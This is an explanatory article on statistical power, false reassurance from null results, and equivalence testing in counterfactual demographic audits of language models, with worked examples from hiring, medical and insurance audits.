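# Statistical power and false reassurance in counterfactual demographic audits of language models

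## What a counterfactual demographic audit measures, and what a null result can mean

A counterfactual demographic audit tests a language model for discrimination. An auditor gives the model the same material more than once, changes only a sign of race, sex, age or another attribute, and compares the answers. Often the material is a résumé, submitted once under the name Emily Walsh and once under the name Lakisha Washington, with identical schools, jobs and dates. Each time, the model decides whether the applicant gets an interview. Because the applicant's record is the same, any difference between the two decisions must come from the name or from random variation in the model's answers.

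Auditors have run such tests on hiring, lending, medical triage and pain treatment. Many of these audits report "no significant difference" between groups. An audit can get this result because it is too small to detect a worrying disparity, but readers often take it to mean that the model is fair.

### From employers to language models

The design comes from research on human employers. British researchers were testing employers with written applications by 1970. In the United States, researchers also sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same job. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes the weaknesses of using actors. Two people are never identical in everything an employer might notice, the actors know the purpose of the study, and the expense keeps the number of pairs so low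 that one badly matched pair can determine the result.

In their own experiment, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious paper résumés, randomly assigning each a distinctively White or distinctively African American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African American names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. For about 88% of the advertisements, employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. They favoured the White applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and the African American applicants for 3.5%, and this imbalance was the evidence of discrimination.

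An employer who received one résumé under two names would presumably notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A language model carries nothing over between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the identical résumé under both names and compare the results directly. This makes the comparison more precise, which is one reason auditors like the method. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a hiring study by Prasanna Tambe and colleagues in which the adverse impact ratio, a common auditing measure, gave results too imprecise for strong conclusions. The team then used matched applications and found gaps that were often just a few percentage points across 11 models, with women and racial minorities rated slightly above White men.

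### Cases, cues, draws and pairs

The base text, here a résumé, is the *case*. The *cue* is the part of the prompt that signals group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or an explicit label. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put 40 names into each of 12 cases in each of three domains (hiring, lending and medical triage), making 480 prompts per domain. Names are convenient cues, but they rarely signal one attribute alone, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out. Bertrand and Mullainathan had also worried that some employers would not notice the names or would not recognise their racial content.

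A *draw* is one answer sampled from the model for one exact prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) took 100 draws for each combination of 40 names and 42 prompt templates, for a total of 168,000 answers.

Two prompts that share a case and differ only in the cue form a *pair*. The *contrast* is the average difference in outcome between one group and a reference group. When the outcome is yes or no, only *discordant pairs*, those whose two prompts receive different decisions, contribute to the contrast. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications with Black-associated and White-associated names. Between 2% and 15% of pairs were discordant, depending on the model.

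A contrast can be near zero even when many pairs are discordant. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model in that panel, gave different decisions in 2,803 pairs, but 1,382 of those favoured the White name and 1,421 the Black name, so the contrast was only 0.16 points. The contrast alone does not show whether names helped or hurt individual applicants or the model was just inconsistent.

### An audit with 100 pairs

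Suppose a model shortlists applicants with Black-associated names 4 percentage points less often than applicants with White-associated names, on identical résumés. Among 10,000 Black applicants, 400 fewer would reach the shortlist. In 7% of résumé pairs the model shortlists only the White-named version, and in 3% only the Black-named one, so 10% of pairs are discordant. An auditor who doesn't know these rates has 100 pairs to test.

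On average she will find ten discordant pairs, split seven to three. The usual test for such data is McNemar's, which ignores the agreeing pairs and compares the split with the even split expected by chance. If *b* pairs go one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is z = (b − c) / √(b + c), here 4 / √10, or about 1.26. A result is significant at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

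The *p-value* expresses the same comparison as a probability. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten tosses of a fair coin split seven to three, or more unevenly, about 34% of the time. (The normal approximation behind the z statistic gives 21%.) Both figures are far above 5%, so the auditor reports no significant difference, even though her sample reproduced the true gap exactly. With ten discordant pairs, she would have needed a split of at least nine to one to report a significant difference.

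*Power* is the probability, calculated before the study, that the test will detect a disparity of a stated size if one exists. For a 4-point gap in this design, it is about 24% by the normal approximation. With an exact version of McNemar's test, which many textbooks advise for small samples, power falls to about 15%. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that this exact test is too conservative, and they advised against reporting it. A better test raises power a little, but power stays low because there are so few discordant pairs.

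The *confidence interval* is more informative than the p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes a 95% interval as the range of effect sizes that would each give a p-value above 0.05 when tested against the data. The 95% refers to how often such intervals contain the true value over many valid studies, not to the chance that this one does. The auditor's estimate of 4 points has a standard error, its typical sampling error, of about 3.1 points, so the interval runs from roughly −2 to +10. Her data fit a 10-point gap against Black applicants as well as they fit a 2-point gap in their favour. Without matching, if she had compared 100 White-named résumés with 100 different Black-named ones and the model had shortlisted about half of them, the standard error would have been about 7 points.

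The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true disparity that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* puts it at about 2.8 standard errors, which here is nearly 9 points. Since only 10% of pairs are discordant, a 9-point gap would require almost all of those pairs to differ in the same direction. An estimate can reach significance at only about 70% of the minimum detectable effect, or roughly 6 points here. The quarter of small audits that detect the 4-point gap will therefore mostly overstate it, reporting 6 points or more, because smaller estimates seldom reach significance.

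### Three meanings of "no significant difference"

A null result, one that does not reach statistical significance, can mean that there is no disparity, that the disparity is too small to matter, or that it is large enough to matter but the audit failed to detect it. The p-value does not show which is true, though people often think it does. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of p-values and confidence intervals were widespread, even among participants with advanced statistical training.

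Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that its designers considered worthwhile. Its investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

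Young and Matthews (2026) reported an interval of similar width in a recent audit of language models, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, but interpreted it more carefully. They varied the race and sex of patients in descriptions of painful conditions and obtained two null results that support quite different claims. On pain ratings, every difference between groups was equivalent to zero within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. On the decision to give a strong opioid, their first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, and they called this no detected difference, "not proof of none".

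Vohra and Ravikiran write that "A null means nothing without a detection floor". How to interpret a null result depends on where the confidence interval lies relative to the smallest disparity that matters, a limit the auditor has to set before seeing the data. If the whole interval falls inside the limit, the disparity is either absent or too small to matter. No finite audit can distinguish between the two, but for most decisions the distinction makes little difference. If the interval extends past the limit, the audit has not ruled out a disparity that matters.

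A null result does not rule out a disparity, even when the audit had high power to detect it. Greenland and colleagues warn that a test can have 90% power against some disparity and return a non-significant p-value, even though the data fit that disparity better than they fit zero. Power is useful for planning an audit, but interpreting its results requires the confidence interval.

Accumulating null results does not turn them into evidence of absence. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of fibrinolytic drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five trials reached statistical significance, but the pooled results showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Similarly, several small audits of the same model on comparable tasks may each miss a disparity that their pooled results would reveal.

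### When the audit is very large

Large audits can lead to the opposite error. Wasserstein and Lazar note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is big enough. Two results from Gao and colleagues, whose gender comparison used 48,048 pairs per model, offer a comparison with the invented audit. Positive gaps favour White or male names.

| Audit | Pairs | Discordant pairs | Gap (points) | 95% interval | Significant at 5%? |
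|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, average result | 100 | 10 | +4 | −2.1 to +10.1 | No |
| GPT-5.4-mini, race | 24,024 | 1,775 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 | No |
| Gemma-4-31B, gender | 48,048 | 1,085 | −0.18 | −0.34 to −0.03 | Yes |

The last two rows both rule out a gap of even half a point in either direction, while the first leaves room for a gap of 10 points. The last two therefore reveal similar things about the model, even though sorting by significance would group the first two together. The Gemma result would not remain significant after a correction for the thirteen models tested on gender, but a gap of 0.41 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same comparison was significant at the 1% level. For scale, the field experiment on Fortune 500 employers that Gao and colleagues modeled their study on found a racial gap of 1.6 points. Whether 0.18 points is trivial depends on the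 use. It amounts to 18 applicants in 10,000, and a screening tool that handles millions of applications might warrant a stricter limit than a single firm would set.

### What equal treatment leaves out

Even a narrow interval around zero supports only the claim that a model is fair in one sense, that it treats matched cases the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 of them rest on this idea of fairness. They argue that groups should sometimes be treated differently. For example, under United States law, a shop that bans headwear may forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but it must reasonably accommodate a hijab. A model that treated the two alike would pass a test of identical treatment even though it had applied the law incorrectly.

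Requiring identical treatment is easier to defend in résumé screening, but it can still miss unlawful discrimination. Salinas and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court found that requiring a high school diploma for promotion unlawfully excluded Black employees at a higher rate, because the company could not show that the diploma was relevant to the job. Swapping names would not expose such a rule, because both versions of each résumé would list the same diploma and get the same result.

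A model can also treat groups alike because it judges all applicants poorly. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms for bias and for the ability to tell relevant from irrelevant experience. Several that looked relatively unbiased failed the second test, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". In the extreme case, a model that shortlists every applicant would show a contrast of exactly zero in any audit, however many pairs it used.

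## Deciding how small a disparity must be, and testing for it

To report that a disparity is too small to matter, an auditor must set an *equivalence margin* before seeing any data. This is the largest disparity she is prepared to dismiss. If she sets it at 2 points, a true gap of 1.5 points in either direction counts as negligible, but a gap of 2.5 points does not. An *equivalence test* then checks whether the data are precise enough to conclude that the true gap is within the margin.

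The margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, so no statistical formula can produce it. Auditors can borrow a figure from employment law, field experiments, clinical practice or earlier audits, or they can work one out from the number of people affected. These approaches can give margins that differ by a factor of ten.

### Choosing a margin

The best-known threshold in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, which appears in the 1978 guidelines on employee selection (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

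Because the rule is a ratio, the gap it allows in percentage points depends on the model's selection rate. If a model shortlists 10% of applicants with White-associated names, the rule allows a rate of 8% for applicants with Black-associated names, a gap of 2 points. If the model shortlists 60%, the rule allows 48%, a gap of 12 points. An auditor who wants a margin in percentage points therefore has to say which selection rate she used for the conversion. She also has to say whether she is counting acceptances or rejections. In the second example, the model rejects 52% of applicants with Black-associated names and 40% of those with White-associated names, so the first group is 30% more likely to be rejected.

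The guidelines do not treat four-fifths as a safe harbour. Smaller differences may still amount to adverse impact if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. The rule also fits counterfactual audits poorly, because it applies to real pools of applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. In a counterfactual audit the résumés are identical apart from the names. At exactly four-fifths, Black-named applicants would therefore lose a net one in five of the places they would have won under White names, which is a large loss to call negligible.

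The guidelines may be rescinded. Law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind them, though they were still in effect then. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Employers would still be liable for adverse impact after a rescission, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

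Field experiments on human employers provide another yardstick, because they measure how much discrimination applicants already face. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of 3.2 points, and Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, found one of 2.1 points among Fortune 500 companies. But with a margin of 3.2 points, a model could pass while discriminating almost as much as employers in Boston and Chicago did, and those results are famous because people found them unacceptable. The 3.2-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.7 to 4.7 points. When drug regulators compare a new drug with an established one, they commonly start from the low end of the interval for the established drug's benefit and require the new drug to preserve a share of it, often half. The same approach here would give a margin of about 0.9 points.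 Selectivity also matters, since 3.2 points was a third of the callback rate for White-named applicants in 2001 and 2002 but would be only a twentieth of the selection rate at a firm that shortlists 60% of applicants.

In medicine, an auditor can base the threshold on the smallest difference a patient would notice. Young and Matthews's margin of one point on a 0-to-10 pain scale is a threshold of this kind, and pain researchers often put the smallest noticeable change at between one and two points. However, these thresholds apply to individual patients, while a contrast is an average. An average gap of half a point could mean that a model rates every Black patient's pain half a point lower, which nobody would notice, or that it rates the pain of one Black patient in four two points lower and the rest the same. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe an opioid, have no smallest noticeable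 difference to look up, because a patient either gets the drug or doesn't. The auditor has to decide how many patients may lose the drug because of a disparity.

Earlier audits are a convenient but weak basis for setting the margin. They show what models usually do, which may not be acceptable, and small audits that reached significance will mostly have overstated the gap. One convention from replication research in psychology avoids the inflated estimate by setting the margin at the effect that the earlier study had a one-in-three chance of detecting. For the invented audit with 100 pairs, that would be about 4.7 points. This margin is wide only because the earlier audit was small, and a 4-point gap, which falls within it, harms applicants just as much regardless of that audit's size.

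The most direct way to set the margin is to count the people affected. With a margin of 2 points, a firm that screens 5,000 Black applicants a year could deny 100 of them a place on the shortlist and still pass. A vendor whose model screens 3 million could deny 60,000. If the limit were 100 lost places, the vendor's margin would have to be about 0.003 points, and no feasible audit could confirm that a gap was that small. For very large systems, the auditor therefore can't set the margin from total harm alone and also has to consider the risk to each applicant. The count is still worth publishing, because "60,000 people" is much easier to judge than "2 points".

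Regulators sometimes simply choose a threshold. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) describes a draft regulation from the Colorado Division of Insurance that allows approval rates to differ by 5 percentage points and prices by 5% of the mean premium.

If the invented model from earlier shortlists 50% of White-named applicants, its 4-point gap means that it shortlists 46% of Black-named ones. Whether this gap is small enough to dismiss depends on where the margin came from.

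| Basis for the margin | Margin (points) | Is a 4-point gap inside it? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, at a 50% selection rate | 10 | Yes |
| Colorado's draft insurance regulation | 5 | Yes |
| Gap among Boston and Chicago employers | 3.2 | No |
| Gap among Fortune 500 employers | 2.1 | No |
| At most 100 lost places per 10,000 applicants | 1 | No |

### Two one-sided tests

The usual procedure, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), comes from drug regulation. A company that makes a generic drug must show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original does, and failing to find a difference is not enough. Huang and Hooker credit Schuirmann (1987) with introducing TOST for this purpose.

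The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that there is no disparity. An equivalence test instead presumes a disparity large enough to matter, meaning at least as large as the margin, unless there is enough evidence to reject that presumption. If D is the true contrast and δ is the margin, the null hypothesis is |D| ≥ δ and the alternative is |D| < δ.

A disparity can exceed the margin in either direction, so the auditor tests each direction separately. Let *d* be the estimated contrast and SE its standard error. She computes z₁ = (d + δ) / SE to rule out a gap of δ or more in favour of Black-named applicants, and z₂ = (δ − d) / SE to rule out one in favour of White-named applicants. She can claim equivalence only if both exceed 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level. She reports the larger of the two p-values.

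The two tests don't need the correction that multiple tests usually require, because the true gap cannot be both above +2 and below −2. If it is beyond one of those limits, a false claim of equivalence requires the test for that limit to reject wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The condition on z₁ rearranges to d − 1.645 × SE > −δ, and the condition on z₂ to d + 1.645 × SE < δ. The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so the audit passes exactly when the whole interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves 5% in one tail. Some auditors use a 95% interval instead, which is stricter because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

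Suppose that four invented audits all use a margin of 2 points, with positive gaps favouring White names.

| Audit | Estimate | 90% interval | Differs significantly from zero? | Verdict | Achieved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 | No | Equivalent | 1.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Equivalent | 1.6 |
| C | 1.5 | −3.0 to 6.0 | No | Inconclusive | 6.0 |
| D | 4.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 | Yes | Larger than the margin | 5.5 |

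In audit A the standard error is about 0.67, so z₁ is 2.3 / 0.67, or about 3.4, and z₂ is 1.7 / 0.67, or about 2.5. Both are above 1.645, and the larger p-value is about 0.006. Audit B found a gap that is almost certainly real and almost certainly smaller than 2 points. A conventional report would describe B as showing bias and both A and C as showing no significant difference, even though C is compatible with a gap three times the margin. Only audit D has an interval wholly outside the margin. A fifth audit with an interval from 1 to 3 would show that a gap exists, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

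Requiring adequate power in addition to a nonsignificant result can pass a less precise audit and fail a more precise one. Drug companies used to use this "power approach", which Schuirmann compared with his own procedure. Suppose that two audits each estimate a gap of 1 point and that the margin is still 2. The smaller audit has a standard error of 0.7. It passes under the power approach because its result is not significant and it had 82% power to detect a 2-point gap. The larger audit has a standard error of 0.4. It fails because its result is significant, even though its estimate is more precise and its 90% interval, 0.3 to 1.7, rules out a 2-point gap. Under the equivalence test, the larger audit passes, and the smaller one is inconclusive because its 90% interval reaches 2.15.

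Equivalence testing also removes the advantage of running a weak study. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2022), in *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, studied computerised exams that diagnose learning disabilities among students in Israel, where developers have to decide whether men and women need separate models. Separate models are expensive, so if the decision rests on a significance test, developers have an incentive to use small samples or imprecise measurements, which make them less likely to find a difference. A vendor with something to hide has the same incentive to use the audit with 100 pairs, which misses a 4-point gap about three times in four. That audit could not pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, because its 90% interval extends about 5 points on either side of the estimate and cannot fit inside a band 4 points wide.

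### The achieved bound

The last column of the table gives the *achieved bound*, the smallest margin within which the collected data would support equivalence. It is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. For the audit with 100 pairs, it is about 9 points. For Gao and colleagues' results on race in GPT-5.4-mini and gender in Gemma-4-31B, it is about 0.4 and 0.3 points, respectively.

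A reader who disagrees with the auditor's margin can compare the achieved bound with her own margin. If she thinks that only gaps below 1.5 points are negligible, audit A still passes and audit B does not. The auditor must still set a margin in advance, because an auditor who has already seen the bound can always pass by choosing a margin just above it. The bound should also be reported with the interval, because audits C and D have similar bounds even though C was largely uninformative and D found a substantial disparity.

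Researchers outside fairness have started to report such bounds. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked each model whether anything had changed. The models scored about 50.07% on separating real alterations from sham ones, where guessing scores 50%. Ferrara used an equivalence test to bound the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points, rather than just calling the result non-significant, so readers can see how much ability the experiment could have missed.

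The bound is reliable only if the interval used to calculate it is, and the simplest interval formulas fail when discordant pairs are rare. If an auditor tests 20 pairs and the model gives matching decisions in all of them, the usual standard error is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, and the audit appears to prove equivalence at any margin. But a model that gave different decisions in 14% of pairs would produce 20 matching pairs about 5% of the time. If those differences all favored the same group, the gap would be 14 percentage points. Score-based or exact intervals avoid this problem.

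### Testing one direction, or computing a probability

Some auditors care only about disparities that hurt a group with a history of discrimination. They can use a *non-inferiority test*, which keeps just one of the two one-sided tests. With a margin of 2 points, the model passes if the upper end of the 90% interval for the disparity against that group is below 2, however far the lower end extends. Drug trials often use this design because it is fine for a new drug to be better than the old one.

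The analogy does not hold for hiring. A model with an interval from −6.0 to 1.4 would pass, even though it might be shortlisting White-named applicants 6 points less often. Title VII protects those applicants too, and Seyfarth quotes the EEOC as saying that Title VII's protections "apply equally to all American workers". The possibility is not remote, since the small gaps that Tambe and colleagues found ran in that direction. A two-sided test is the safer default, and an auditor who considers one direction worse can set a tighter margin on that side.

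An auditor can use Bayesian methods to calculate the probability that the disparity is inside the margin. Readers often mistake a p-value for this probability. The auditor starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible she thought each disparity was before the audit, and updates it with the data. If her prior gives all disparities equal weight, the probability that the true gap is within 2 points is about 99% for audit A, more than 99% for B, 47% for C and 1% for D. These probabilities are easier to explain than a pair of one-sided tests, and here they lead to the same conclusions.

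The weakness is that a confident prior can largely determine the result. Suppose the auditor of C believed beforehand that gaps are usually within a point of zero, and used a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 point. After the audit, she would report a 96% probability that the gap is negligible, but her prior had already put that probability at 95%. Anyone who reports such a probability should also report what it was before the audit.

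*Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data, have a similar problem. To compute one, the auditor has to specify how large she would expect a disparity to be if one existed. If she expects gaps of about 10 points, audit C favours "no disparity" by about 3 to 1. If she expects gaps of about 2 points, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. In the first case she can report some evidence of no disparity, even though the audit could not exclude a gap of 6 points. A simpler Bayesian method is to check whether a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true gap with 95% probability given the prior, lies inside the margin. This follows the same logic as the equivalence test, and with a flat prior it gives nearly the same answer as a 95% confidence interval.

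### Prior authorization

Two 2026 papers apply equivalence margins to automated decisions about insurance. Both compare different people or places instead of changing a cue in the same case, so neither is a counterfactual audit, but they show how much the results depend on the margin.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, evaluated their own company's product. In prior authorization, a health insurer decides whether a treatment meets its criteria before agreeing to pay for it. Anterior's system uses language models to read a patient's records, then recommends approval or escalation to a human reviewer. The team compared error rates rather than approval rates, because medical criteria legitimately differ by age and sex. They counted an error whenever the system disagreed with the nurses who reviewed the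 same 7,166 cases. They set a margin of 5 percentage points and required the whole 95% interval to fall inside it.

| Comparison | Error rates | 95% interval for the difference (points) | Power to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |
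| Non-White and White patients | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |

The margin of 5 percentage points is generous. The system makes errors in about 6% of cases, so a group with an error rate of nearly 11% could still fall inside the margin. Selvaraj and colleagues describe 5 points as the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work, but they don't explain how they arrived at that figure. The choice of margin hardly matters for sex and age, because both intervals would also fit inside a margin of 2 points.

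This matters for race, where the interval barely fits inside the 5-point margin. The team could have reported that the system treated White and non-White patients equivalently, but they called the result inconclusive because the comparison had only 51% power and they required 80%. Schuirmann's comparison suggests that once an interval lies inside the margin, there are better reasons for caution than low power. The team's adjusted results provide one. After they controlled for the medical guideline and one other characteristic at a time, all three intervals for race crossed the margin. Each was wider than the whole 10-point band from −5 to +5, so it could not have fit inside the band whatever the estimate was. Race was missing from 87% of the records, and only 164 patients were identifiably non-White.

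### Car insurance and the burden of proof

Huang and Hooker propose an equivalence test as the standard for regulating insurance prices. They object to the Colorado draft because it begins with a significance test, which a model passes if none of the differences between racial groups is significant at the 5% level, whatever their size. An insurer can pass simply because it has little data, while a large insurer needs a further check to show that its differences are trivial. They would require the insurer to show that its price gap is within the regulator's margin, because the insurer controls the system.

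Under their protocol, an insurer passes if the confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which leads to more data collection and does not count as a pass. This third verdict answers the obvious objection to shifting the burden, that a regulator would fail small firms just because they are small. Those firms still bear the cost of gathering more data. That cost is modest in an audit of a language model because the auditor can generate more matched prompts, whereas an insurer's data are limited by how many customers it has.

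They tried the protocol on quotes that ProPublica, a news organisation, had collected from 34 car insurers in Illinois. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry, at addresses in 923 zip codes. They compared zip codes where at least half of residents were not White with the rest, after adjusting for average insurance losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer needed a price ratio within the four-fifths limits and a gap of no more than 5% of the mean premium ($18.51 a year). All 34 failed, with gaps of $34 to $158.

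The four-fifths limit allows one group to pay up to 25% more than the other, so the 5% limit determines every result. Under the four-fifths limit alone, based on the 90% intervals in the paper's full results, 17 insurers would have passed, 8 would have had insufficient information and 9 would have failed. These results contradict the paper's statement that none of the intervals approaches the four-fifths limit. Half of the insurers therefore pass under one regulatory margin and fail under the other. Even within the 5% limit, an insurer with 100,000 customers in the affected zip codes could collect up to $1.85 million a year from the gap.

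The protocol applies the dollar limit to the estimated gap without allowing for its uncertainty, so it could clear an insurer whose estimated gap was small by chance. This made no difference here, because even the lowest bound of any interval corresponds to prices nearly 8% higher. The findings are also limited as evidence about particular insurers, because they concern one type of driver and whole neighbourhoods, and because the insurance industry disputed ProPublica's measure of risk.

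Huang and Hooker's main concern is a technical problem that affects any equivalence test. Most pricing algorithms always give the same quote for the same details, but the usual standard errors assume random variation. For one insurer, the correct standard error was almost 1.8 times the usual one. A standard error that is too small makes the interval too narrow, so a system can pass an equivalence test it should fail.

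### Objections to equivalence testing

A developer who chooses the margin can choose one that its product will meet. Anterior set its own margin at 5 points, and the mathematics would also have allowed 10. Fixing the margin before collecting the data prevents the crudest manipulation, and Huang and Hooker's protocol requires this, as well as choosing the outcome measure and the method for standard errors in advance. But a developer who has already tested a model privately will know which margins it will meet. Publishing the achieved bound protects readers better, because they can then apply their own margin. For a decision with legal or medical consequences, someone other than the developer should set the margin.

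When developers choose the number of cases for a significance test, they also decide how large a disparity could be reported as "no significant difference". Readers can dispute a stated margin of 5 points more easily than a sample size whose implications they have to work out.

A second objection is that averages can hide disparities that cancel out. Suppose that a model favours White names by 5 points for engineering jobs and Black names by 5 points for nursing jobs, and that an audit covers both equally. The overall contrast is zero, so with enough pairs the model will pass the audit at any reasonable margin, although it discriminates in both kinds of job. Anterior's measure could hide a similar problem because it adds false approvals (3.2% of cases) to unnecessary escalations (2.8%). If the system delayed care for one group more often through unnecessary escalations but wrongly approved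 that group's requests less often, the groups' total error rates could still match.

An auditor can test each type of job or error against its own margin, provided she chose the categories in advance. She can also measure differences so that they don't cancel. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini describe three levels at which two predictive models can be equivalent: their coefficients, their predictions for individuals, and their overall accuracy. They prove that, with suitable thresholds, equivalence at each level implies equivalence at the next. The converse is false, since two models with the same accuracy can disagree about many individuals. Their test for individuals therefore uses the average absolute difference between predictions, so that differences of +5 and −5 average 5 instead of zero.

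For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs that are discordant, whichever group gains. Random variation in a model's answers tends to cancel out of the contrast, but every random change of answer adds to the flip rate. A model that ignores names can still have a flip rate well above zero, so an auditor has to compare that rate with how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

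Finally, an audit is harder to pass when it covers several groups. If a fair model has an 80% chance of passing each of five comparisons, its chance of passing all five is about 33% if the comparisons are independent. The chance will usually be higher, because the comparisons share a reference group and tend to succeed or fail together. To have at least an 80% chance of passing all five even if they were independent, the model would need about a 96% chance of passing each one.

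In exchange for requiring all five comparisons to pass, the auditor doesn't have to correct for making five of them. If even one group faces a gap as large as the margin, the audit wrongly clears that group at most 5% of the time, so it wrongly clears the whole set no more often than that. This protection disappears if she announces only the comparisons that passed. With five independent comparisons whose true gaps all equal the margin, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 23%.

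Auditors may also merge groups to make up for low power. Selvaraj and colleagues combined all non-White patients to get enough cases, and acknowledge that coarse groupings can hide differences within them. A merged category brings back the problem with averages, since the system could make more errors for Black patients and fewer for Asian patients while the combined rate stayed inside the margin. Auditors can avoid this by testing more cases from each group, which is much easier when they write the cases themselves than when they depend on medical records that rarely mention race.

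## Choosing the number of cases, names and wordings

Writing a new case takes an auditor time, while rerunning an existing prompt takes almost none. Repeating prompts is therefore the easiest way to build a large sample, but it adds much less information than the number of calls suggests. Suppose she submits one résumé 5,000 times as Emily Walsh and 5,000 times as Lakisha Washington. She will know very precisely how the model treats that résumé under those two names. But her 10,000 calls amount to a single observation about race in hiring, because another résumé might show a different gap, and she can't tell whether the gap she found comes from race or from something peculiar to one of the names.

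Treating them as 10,000 observations is an error called *pseudoreplication*. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits Hurlbert with formalising one version of it, in which researchers pool repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide for psychologists, explains that the error is tempting because repeated answers to one prompt may well be independent draws from the model's output distribution, though they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to plan around the number of independent units rather than the number of answers.

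### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose that an audit has K cases, M names per group and R draws per prompt, and that every case appears under every name. The variance of the contrast, which is the square of its standard error, is roughly

(case variance) / K + 2 × (name variance) / M + 2 × (draw variance) / (K × M × R)

The case variance measures how much the true gap between groups differs from case to case. Differences in résumé quality don't add to it, because a strong résumé does better under every name and that advantage cancels out of the gap. The name variance measures how differently the model treats names within the same group. It counts twice because each group has its own names. The draw variance is the random variation in answers to one prompt. For a yes-or-no decision it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, so a draw variance of 0.2 means that the model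 accepts a given application about 28% or 72% of the time.

The formula assumes that the auditor sampled her cases and names at random from the larger sets she wants to describe, and that draws are independent. It also assumes that each name has the same effect in every case. If a name's effect varies between cases, the variance has another term, which shrinks as K × M grows.

Suppose an audit uses 12 cases and five names per group. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 (5 percentage points) across cases, names have a standard deviation of 0.02 (2 points), and the draw variance is 0.2. With one draw per prompt, cases contribute 0.00021 to the variance, names 0.00016 and draws 0.00667. The standard error is 8.4 points, and the minimum detectable effect, at 2.8 standard errors, is about 23 points. With 100 draws per prompt, the draw contribution falls to 0.00007, but the case and name contributions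 stay the same.

| Cases | Names per group | Draws per prompt | Model calls | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 120 | 23 |
| 12 | 5 | 100 | 12,000 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 5 | No limit | No limit | 5.4 |
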